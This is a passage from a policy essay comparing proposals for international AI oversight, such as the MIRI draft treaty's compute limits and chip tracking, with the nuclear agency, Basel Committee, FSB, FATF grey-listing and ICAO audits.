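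The draft sets its limits in FLOP, like Belfield's scheme, but far lower:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must first hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology. For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10<sup>23</sup>.

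DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training at a scale companies had already passed when Scher and colleagues wrote.

The draft would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so cheating on a small scale would be possible but slow. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give fourteen days' notice before moving them. Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

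The draft also restricts research, which has no close counterpart in the nuclear agency's routine work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could match one that uses 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore bans work on more efficient training methods and chips, and provides for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also argues that limits on computing power are not enough, because progress would continue through better data and algorithms.

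A technical body would run all this under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The arrangement would therefore be confederal for the two leading powers, since neither could be bound against its will. The Council could also amend the treaty without consulting the other parties, which could only make recommendations and would be bound by rules they had no vote on.

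Under the draft, inspectors from either China or the United States can stop a declared training run by withholding approval, so disagreement favours caution. But both countries must also consent to a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site and to a finding that a party has broken the treaty. If either country cheated, it could block both the inspection and the finding. Scher and colleagues partly provide for this by having the two countries' intelligence services keep working independently of the technical body, which would share everything it learns with them.

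As a last resort, the draft lets any party take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes on data centres, on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. Nothing in the nuclear agency's statute is as drastic. Sanctions and other measures should come first unless time is short. The Council reviews the action, but the state need not wait for permission, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes also show how an attack can end the inspections that everyone else relies on.

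A party may leave after twelve months' notice, but during that time it must cooperate while the others ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Since protective actions can also target non-members, leaving would not free a state from the central prohibition. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a gradual path that begins with a joint promise by the two powers not to use AI against critical infrastructure, continues with notification of large training runs, and ends with verified limits.

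### What else is on offer

These two schemes are more detailed than most. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. The mildest would only assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, or provide a forum for governments. Others would run joint research, respond to emergencies or share AI's benefits. Only two of the seven, coordinating regulation and enforcing restrictions, come close to what an AI authority would have to do.

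The proposed agencies differ widely in their powers. Lewis Ho and others would have an organisation set standards and check compliance through companies' own reports or by detecting large data centres. Robert Trager and others propose certifying countries and restricting trade with those that fail. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, demand audits and restrict deployment. Rumman Chowdhury wants a body funded by AI companies that could make decisions binding on them and halt the use of a model. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez would let developers contest an international alert about their systems before an arbitration board. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a watchdog with legal authority to intercept unlawful attempts to build human-level AI. Alexey Turchin and others describe their proposed agency as "functionally equivalent to a world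 government", though it would be designed only to contain AI.

Some proposals would replace companies instead of regulating them. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activity. Andrea Miotti's proposed "Multilateral AGI Consortium" would similarly run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a moratorium would bar anyone else from training models above a set size. Such a body would not have to inspect private developers, but it would have to find any secret rival, and its own staff would control the most dangerous models.

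### Which of these are federal

The five questions separate the designs more clearly than their names do.

| Question | Nuclear agency | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | States, by treaty and by agreements with the agency | Members agree on standards and put them into national law | The United States and China, by consensus, once the treaty is in force |
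| Who inspects? | The agency | National regulators first, agency auditors later | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services |
| Who decides on breach? | The Board of Governors, by vote | The agency assesses compliance | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who imposes the cost? | The Security Council, subject to veto, and individual states | Chip-exporting states | Individual parties, by sanctions or in the last resort by force |
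| Can a member leave? | Yes, the treaty requires three months' notice | Not specified, but it would risk losing chips | Yes, after twelve months' notice |

The nuclear agency is not federal in the strict sense. Its inspectors enter power stations under an agreement that the government has signed, and the agency addresses its findings to that government. The Board's vote on a breach is its most federal feature. States can use their right to leave the treaty, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb.

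Belfield's agency is also confederal. Its standards apply to companies through national law, and the penalty is a refusal to trade. Trager's certification scheme has the same structure.

The MIRI draft is largely federal for every country except the two that run it. Its technical body can order a developer to pause a training run, and its Council can change the rules for all parties, but states impose the penalties. Chowdhury's body, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog, Turchin's agency and Miotti's consortium would be strictly federal if they had the powers their proposers describe. The authority Altman proposes would be too if its restrictions bound companies directly, although the nuclear agency he models it on has no such power.

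### One body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of other international regimes to weigh the general case for a central body. They argue that it would be more efficient than a scattered set of institutions and would carry more political weight. It could also discourage forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body is likely to favour it. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They conclude that whether to centralise depends on the details, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

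Later proposals develop these arguments further. The first argument for a single body is that separate national regulators would leave gaps. Belfield worries about a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by barely regulating them, as tax havens attract money. A regulator that tracks only domestic chips cannot tell whether a missing shipment has gone to a neighbouring country with lax controls or to a secret laboratory, so a chip register is of little use unless it is nearly complete. Common standards would also save companies from supplying the same information in many formats, though regulators could agree on a format without an agency.

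A single body may also be quicker in a crisis. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the training thresholds at once if delay would be dangerous, and the change stands for thirty days before the Council must approve it. A network of regulators would have to persuade each government to change its own rules. Some might do so within hours, but a developer could still train under the old rules in any country that had not changed them.

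Establishing such a body would be slow. *International AI Institutions* recounts that the nuclear agency opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, gained its leading role in non-proliferation from the 1968 treaty and received stronger verification powers only in 1997. Four decades would be far too slow for AI. Defenders can reply that governments sometimes move faster under pressure. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. None of those proposals for international control succeeded, however, so the period is better evidence that crises prompt negotiations than that they produce agreements.

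A second danger is capture, in which the regulated or the powerful come to control the regulator. The critic Jeremy Howard argues that central control of frontier models would favour companies that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal the models. States have the same suspicion of one another. In a study that Hatz summarises, Benjamin Boudreaux and others conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agency that certified other countries while the United States and its allies built the best models would invite the same response.

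If one body does all the inspecting, everyone loses their information when it fails or a state expels it. Anyone who broke into it might also obtain every developer's secrets. Because of the first danger, the draft by Scher and colleagues does not rely on the technical body alone. It gives up some of the efficiency of a single body so that two rivals can check that body's work. National institutes that test models separately would offer similar protection against a shared mistake.

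Any rule about AI becomes outdated, but a treaty is especially hard to revise. The MIRI draft therefore lets officials change the thresholds and requires formal amendment only for the fundamentals. This allows the body to act faster, but it also gives officials considerable power over an industry without a new vote in any parliament, so the earlier complaint about technocrats applies here too.

The case for a single body is strongest for tracking chips and enforcing a ban, because one gap can defeat the purpose. Several competing institutes may learn faster how to design tests, because nobody yet knows the best method.

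### Uranium and software

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that private companies lead its development, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is true, but it is a better reason to study nuclear history than to copy the nuclear agency.

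Nuclear inspections depend on being able to weigh material and check that what leaves one store arrives at another. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no seal or scale will show that a second copy exists. Belfield concedes that finished models can't be tracked this way, but argues that inspectors should monitor training as they monitor uranium enrichment, because it needs a huge and visible plant. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts, the power demand of a city of a million people.

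The comparison with enrichment is good but has two important limits. First, owners use AI chips for many harmless purposes, so inspectors must learn what the chips are computing as well as where they are, a technical problem with no settled solution. Second, the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. Nuclear physicists know how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors who watch only for large training runs are also too late to stop a dangerous model that already exists. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's upper limit, and many had published the weights.

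The political difference may be greater than the technical one. Compulsory safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, and the states with nuclear weapons wrote the treaty. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading AI states first, because the most dangerous models will probably appear in the United States or China. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and others argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The two AI powers might come to share a fear of the technology itself, but they would find it much easier to sign a treaty restraining other countries than one letting inspectors into their own data centres.

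Ian Stewart, a critic quoted in *International AI Institutions*, suggests copying a less famous part of the nuclear agency's work. The agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service sends experts to countries that are planning nuclear programmes, to assess whether their regulators are ready. An AI version would examine the national regulator and leave it to inspect the data centres. This service would need far less access to secrets, so governments might accept it sooner, but it could do little about a competent regulator that had been ordered to ignore violations.

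## Financial regulators: common standards, national law and peer review

Financial regulators already work much as Stewart suggests for AI. They examine one another's rules and leave each country to inspect its own companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. None of them can fine a bank or overrule a government. The oldest dates from 1974, so there is a long record of what such bodies achieve.

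### Lax countries and strict ones

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the main industrial countries had set up the Basel Committee. The committee first worked out which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches.

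The harder problem was capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank that makes $100 million of loans with $8 million of capital can lose $8 million and still repay everyone else. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers dislike it because they must spread the profit over more shareholders' money. A country that requires little capital therefore helps its banks lend cheaply and win business abroad. Banks in stricter countries complain, and their regulators come under pressure to relax the rules. Economists call this regulatory competition. Each regulator might prefer strict rules everywhere but be afraid to adopt them if other countries don't.

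In the early 1980s, several Latin American countries could not repay their loans, and it became clear that the largest American banks had too little capital to cover the losses. In 1983 Congress told regulators to raise capital requirements and to press other governments to do the same. American banks objected that Japanese competitors held much less capital. After years of slow talks in Basel, the United States and Britain announced their own joint standard in January 1987. Foreign banks had reason to fear that the two countries would apply it to any bank that wanted to do business in New York or London. Japan soon joined them, and in July 1988 the whole Basel Committee agreed on the standard now known as Basel I.

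Scholars explain this history in two ways. *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) emphasises a shared concern for the safety of the banking system. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted to help their own banks by shifting some of the cost onto Japanese ones. The second account better explains why the talks moved so quickly once the two governments with the most important financial centres acted together. Those governments didn't need a treaty or an international authority, because every large bank needed access to their markets. A similar threat of exclusion might deal with the "compute havens" that worry Belfield, if the haven's companies needed foreign customers.

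### From a Basel text to a binding rule

Basel I required a bank's capital to be at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculated these assets by multiplying each loan by a weight for its riskiness and adding up the results. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, a home mortgage 50 per cent, and a loan to the government of a rich country zero. A bank with $100 million of each would have $150 million of risk-weighted assets and need $12 million of capital. One compromise let banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement, which helped Japanese banks until the Tokyo stock market crashed.

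The Committee's charter states that it "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, now from 28 jurisdictions, and they decide by consensus. Each jurisdiction then has to write the agreed text into its own law. In the United States, three federal agencies write a joint regulation after public consultation. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member governments pass legislation. The standard binds banks only after this step, when the national supervisor can order a bank to raise money, fine it or close it. This arrangement avoids Hamilton's objection, provided that the members pass the law.

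Members of the Basel Committee have mostly adopted its standards, though late. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Committee wrote Basel III, which raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Members had promised to start on 1 January 2013, but only eleven of the 27 jurisdictions then on the Committee had final rules in force by that date, among them China, India, Switzerland and Canada. The United States and the European Union started a year later, and by late 2014 all 27 had rules on capital. According to the Committee's monitoring, large international banks' best-quality capital rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 per cent a decade later. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because investors also wanted safer banks after the crisis. Still, the Committee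 has no legal powers, and it got almost every major banking country to adopt a costly rule within four years of agreeing on it.

The last part of Basel III has gone worse. It limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own estimates of risk. The Committee agreed it in December 2017 for a start in January 2022, then delayed it a year because of the pandemic. Canada introduced it in 2023 but in 2025 stopped increasing the most important limit. The European Union began in 2025 but postponed the rules for trading, while Britain chose 2027. American regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned against it, partly with television advertisements, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision suggested 9 per cent instead. At the end of 2025 the United States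 still had no final rule. European and British officials gave the American delay as a reason for their own, so the regulatory competition of the 1980s, which the Committee was meant to end, had returned among its members.

### Marking one another's rulebooks

Since 2012 the Committee has published assessments of its members' rules. A team of supervisors from other countries compares the national text with the Basel text, section by section, and assesses how much each difference matters for the banks concerned. The team gives one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. By the end of 2016 the teams had covered the capital rules of every member. Several governments corrected their rules during their assessments to avoid a poor grade.

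Peer review had less influence on the largest members. In December 2014 the assessors graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst mark, partly because European law exempts banks from holding capital against the risk that a corporate customer in a derivatives contract will become less creditworthy. The European Union kept the exemption, including in the law that took effect in 2025, and no other member closed its market to European banks.

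A national rule can also match the Basel text but cover too few banks. The standards apply to "internationally active" banks, and each country decides which of its banks qualify. In 2019 American regulators relaxed the requirements for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, did not have to meet the full Basel standard on cash reserves or deduct the paper losses on many of its bonds from its capital. It failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also weaker rules and slow supervision.

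The Committee has at least once compared banks' calculations as well as reading national laws, in an exercise that resembles the joint testing of AI models. In 2013 it gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical loan portfolio and asked each to calculate the risk with its own methods. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, differences in method alone would have changed most banks' ratios by up to one percentage point and a few by as much as two, even though their supervisors all applied the same standard. AI regulators who agree on a test in writing should expect similar differences in results until they have run it on the same model and compared the answers.

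### Reviews without a penalty

The Financial Stability Board is newer and broader. The G20 governments created it in April 2009 out of an earlier forum. Its members are the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions and standard-setting bodies, according to the Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. It has a small secretariat in Basel, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

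Members do promise to undergo peer review. In a country review, the national authorities answer a questionnaire about how they have followed earlier advice, often from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Experts from other members and the secretariat question them and draft a report. A committee of members discusses the draft with the country present, and the Board publishes the final version. In a thematic review, the experts compare how all members have handled one subject, such as bankers' pay, the topic of the first review.

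The February 2024 review of Switzerland gave good advice but also shows the limits of peer review. Eleven months earlier, the Swiss government had arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival, Credit Suisse. The reviewers recommended more staff and stronger powers for the Swiss supervisor, which could not fine banks. It had lacked that power for years, and a peer review in 2012 had not led the Swiss to change that. The Board can't make countries follow its recommendations and doesn't penalize those that ignore them.

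The Financial Stability Board has had more effect where supervisors were ready to act on its decisions. In November 2011 it published a list of 29 banks so large and connected that the failure of one could damage the world economy. National supervisors make these banks hold extra capital, and the Board updates the list every year. Each bank's home supervisor also runs a "college", a standing group in which supervisors from the other countries where the bank operates share information about it. This could carry over to AI fairly directly, with a handful of developers on the list and each developer's home regulator chairing its college.

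### The grey list and the black list

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to stop drug dealers from hiding their profits in banks, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about forty members and forty recommendations, which include requiring banks to identify their customers and ensuring that governments can learn who really owns a company. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards, so the system covers more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which had no part in writing the standards.

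Every jurisdiction goes through a mutual evaluation. Assessors from other countries study its laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers, and give two sets of ratings. The first is for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions that each recommendation requires. The second, introduced in 2013, is for effectiveness, which the assessors judge by eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether the state confiscates their money.

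Countries get much better marks for adopting the standards than for applying them effectively. The Task Force's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that countries had satisfactorily adopted 76 per cent of the recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years before. Yet of 120 jurisdictions assessed, 97 per cent had low or moderate marks for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. About half had adequate laws on finding a company's real owners, but only 9 per cent were effective at it.

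Even the effectiveness ratings may be too generous. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, criticised the evaluations for lacking any good measure of how much money laundering there is, without which nobody can tell whether a policy reduces it. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money laundering policy recovers less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' proceeds and costs businesses more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Any such estimate depends on a guess about the size of a hidden economy, but even if the true share recovered were ten times Pol's estimate, it would still be less than 1 per cent.

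A country enters a further review if it gets twenty or more poor grades out of forty for technical compliance, or low marks on most of the outcomes. It usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the Task Force and the country agree on an action plan, and the country goes on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The worst cases go on the black list, which in 2025 held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Members must tell their banks to take extra care with customers from all three countries, and also to limit business with North Korea and Iran. For countries on the grey list, the Task Force asks banks only to take the listing into account.

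### What a listing costs

Private banks impose most of the cost of being listed. To send money abroad, a bank in a small country needs an account with a larger foreign bank, usually one that can handle dollars. The larger bank, called a correspondent, risks heavy fines if it handles criminal money. Once a country is on the list, every transfer from it needs more checking, and the business may no longer be worthwhile. The correspondent can then charge more or close the account without anyone's permission.

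Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated how gray-listing affected capital inflows in 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. Because listed countries tend to have other troubles that also drive investors away, they used a machine-learning method to select, from a large set of economic and political variables, those that best predicted capital flows and listing, and controlled for them. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending all fell.

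Other studies found smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, found no general effect of blacklisting on capital flows. The studies cover different lists, years and types of money, so they do not flatly contradict one another. The IMF figure is very large for a list that carries no formal sanction. Its method controls only for observable factors, so the estimate may include some effects of a country's other troubles. Listing often seems to hurt countries, but by amounts that vary a great deal.

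Governments behave as if being listed by the Financial Action Task Force harms them. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries, particularly when their banks depended on foreign ones. By 2024 the Task Force had publicly named more than a hundred jurisdictions, and over eighty of them had made the required reforms and been removed from the process. A country cannot avoid being listed by leaving the Task Force, which also lists non-members.

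### Who escapes

In June 2000 the Task Force published its first list, which named fifteen places, including the Cayman Islands, Nauru, Israel and Russia. None was a member at the time, so the members had in effect judged only outsiders. The present system is fairer because members can be listed too, and Turkey and South Africa have both spent time on the grey list. But the big financial centres face little risk. When assessors examined the United States in 2016, they gave it the lowest mark for transparency of company ownership, because anyone could set up an American company without revealing who controlled it. The country had far fewer than twenty poor grades, so no further review followed. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the Task Force raised the mark in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement.

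Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games* (2014), tested how countries compared in practice. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries that set up companies for clients, and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in the small tax havens that had come under heavy international pressure followed the rules considerably more often than firms in rich countries, and some of the worst were American. So the pressure worked on the places that received it. AI regulators could borrow the method by having officials pose as customers to find out whether a developer's safeguards work, which they cannot learn from reading its policies.

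The Task Force also decides by consensus, which protects members that have allies in the group. It suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the Task Force to blacklist Russia, but the Task Force, whose members include China and India, has not done so.

Poor countries, meanwhile, have been harmed by caution that was not always aimed at them. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and some Pacific islands nearly lost their last links to the dollar system. In 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors and to give the least developed countries more time.

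The same complaint about who writes the rules applies to the Basel standards. Regulators from about a dozen rich countries wrote Basel I, and more than a hundred countries adopted it. The Committee admitted China, India, Brazil and others only in 2009, after a crisis that began in the banks of its founding members. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America often adopt Basel rules that fit their banks badly, to reassure foreign investors and regulators. By the standard of cosmopolitan democracy this is a serious fault, although those countries were legally free to refuse.

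Common standards can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts them. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk and relied on credit ratings for much of the rest. Both badly underestimated the risk of American mortgages. Romano (2014) argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that uniform rules had pushed banks everywhere towards the same investments, so they all lost money together. She would let countries depart from the standard, subject to review by other members. AI regulators know even less about their subject than bank regulators did in 2004, so her proposal is attractive for tests of new AI models. It is less attractive for security against theft, because a model stolen from the country with the weakest protections can harm every country.

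### Carney's "technology stability" board

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, became chair of the Financial Stability Board in 2011. He ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis and later the Bank of England. He also argued publicly for Basel III, which, according to The Logic, reportedly angered the head of JPMorgan Chase.

Carney began to apply that experience to AI in June 2026, when the United States restricted access to new models from Anthropic, an American developer. He took this as a warning against relying too heavily on American providers, according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (2026) reports that he saw a "model risk" in AI similar to that of the 2008 crisis and wanted AI infrastructure to have backups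 and more variety. His first concern was therefore overreliance on one supplier rather than dangerous models.

Days later, at a G7 meeting with the heads of AI companies, Sam Altman proposed a forum in which countries could agree on standards, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. This account comes from an OpenAI executive cited in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead the effort, and Carney reportedly said that it could. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere, who also took part, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". Such a group would be narrower than the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair, or the Basel Committee, since China belongs to both.

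In mid-September Carney publicly backed the idea of a global "technology stability" body modelled on his old board, the Financial Stability Board. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such a body with G7 counterparts, having raised AI safety with other G20 countries a few days before. Solomon said that it would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). That would go beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the authorities that examine banks and approve their products but does neither itself. Each of those authorities can close a bank, but most national AI institutes cannot forbid a release. An AI board built on them would therefore have to persuade the developer, or first persuade governments to pass laws.

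On the same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Carney signed a call by twenty countries for stronger oversight. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Solomon, asked the next day whether Canada was taking a leading role, suggested it was not. In November, Carney made a more modest proposal at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. He called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk", citing dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, and proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that Canada's summary of the meeting promised closer cooperation but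 named no coordinating body or timetable.

The existing Financial Stability Board has meanwhile taken up AI as a financial risk. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers about frontier models in August (Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He urged countries to strengthen their cybersecurity (Vasques (2026), *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). A month later he argued that governments must understand and control powerful systems before they turn to regulation (Harding (2026), *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Bank supervisors took a similar approach from the 1970s, sharing information for over a decade before they agreed on a minimum capital ratio, but they could already inspect their own banks and give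 them orders.

### What exclusion would mean for an AI developer

A bank that cannot deal with foreign banks can do little international business. This is why Japan accepted Basel I and why a grey-listed government hurries to change its laws. An AI developer has no single dependence on other countries as strong as this, but it has several weaker ones: it sells to customers abroad, may rent data centres there, and buys chips whose manufacture relies on a few countries. Belfield's chip agreement would exploit the last of these.

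A group of countries could keep a grey list of states that do not supervise their frontier developers properly, similar to the way aviation authorities already certify countries. Hospitals, banks and government offices in the group would have to carry out extra checks before using a model from a listed state, and would be liable if they skipped them. Many would choose another supplier to avoid the checks, and insurers might charge more to cover companies that kept the model. The lost sales would give the developer a reason to ask its own government for proper supervision, without the group having to inspect the developer or give it an order. This could be a serious penalty for a developer that earns much of its income abroad.

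It would work much less well against the countries that matter most. In 1987 the United States and Britain controlled the markets that others needed. In AI, the United States has the leading developers and a huge home market, and the June restrictions showed how much other countries already depend on its models. If Canada and Europe listed the United States, their own companies would lose good tools at once, while American developers would lose only part of their revenue. China's developers also have a large home market. The likely targets would again be smaller states, and a list without the two leading powers would leave out most frontier models.

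Exclusion also fails against a developer that does not need to sell. A bank needs borrowers to earn money from lending, but a company or an army can use a powerful model internally, for research or cyberattacks, without any foreign customers. A ban on buying achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights.

Governments also have a reason to comply with financial rules that they may not have for AI rules. When a bank fails, its home country usually pays for the rescue, so the finance ministry wants the bank to hold enough capital even without foreign scrutiny. A government has less reason to restrain its AI developers if it expects a frontier model to bring it military or economic advantage and much of the harm to fall abroad. Financial standards have also been slow to take effect. Basel I took effect four years after the Committee agreed it, and the final part of Basel III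 was still not fully implemented after eight. AI developers would replace their models many times in eight years.

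## Aviation safety and the certification of countries

A Mexican airliner landing in Atlanta may have a crew licensed in Mexico and a fuselage built in France. American officials cannot check all of this themselves, so they rely on Mexican and French regulators. If they stop trusting a regulator, they can restrict the flights of every airline it supervises, which is a more direct penalty than being put on the financial grey list. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes regulating AI in much the same way.

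### Who does what

In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated for about a month in Chicago and signed a convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. The members elect a council, which adopts minimum standards by a two-thirds vote on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigations. A country that does not follow a standard must tell the others how its own rules differ. ICAO leaves it to national authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, to write the standards into law, license pilots, certify airlines and approve aircraft designs.

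Under the convention's system of mutual recognition, a country must accept another's certificates and licences in place of its own if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. The convention also confirms that each country is sovereign over its airspace, so a government can turn away an aircraft it considers unsafe without a ruling from any court or council. This lets each member penalise another by refusing its flights, whereas Hamilton thought a union could enforce its rules against a member state only by war.

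### Auditing the regulators

ICAO began auditing all its members in 1999, 55 years after the Chicago Convention was signed and after a rise in accidents. Its auditors examine the national regulator instead of the airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, from 2022 to 2024 they used a list of 790 questions, including whether inspectors have a legal right of access to aircraft and whether the regulator keeps training records for its staff. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily. Anyone can compare countries' scores in ICAO's *USOAP Results*.

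The average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024 and 69.8 per cent in 2025, according to the trade publication Aviacionaldia. As with money laundering, countries are better at writing rules than at applying them. In 2024 they averaged 78 per cent for their basic aviation laws, but 63 per cent for monitoring airlines and other licence holders, and 57 per cent for resolving the safety problems they found.

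Some of the scores are old. By the end of 2024, 34 members had received no audit or other check under the system ICAO introduced a decade earlier, and six, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit. Old scores can be misleading because regulators can get worse. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with the previous ones, 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.

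Flying has become much safer since the audits began, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits. The accident record is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole works, but it is hard to tell from it how much the audits contributed.

### What a downgrade costs

ICAO cannot punish a country for a bad score. National authorities, above all the FAA, impose the penalties. Since 1992 the FAA has run its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. It places a country in Category 1 if the country's regulator meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if not. When the FAA downgraded Malaysia in 2019, it pointed out that it was judging the regulator and not any individual airline. A well-run airline can therefore suffer for its government's failings, which gives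 it a reason to press the government to correct them.

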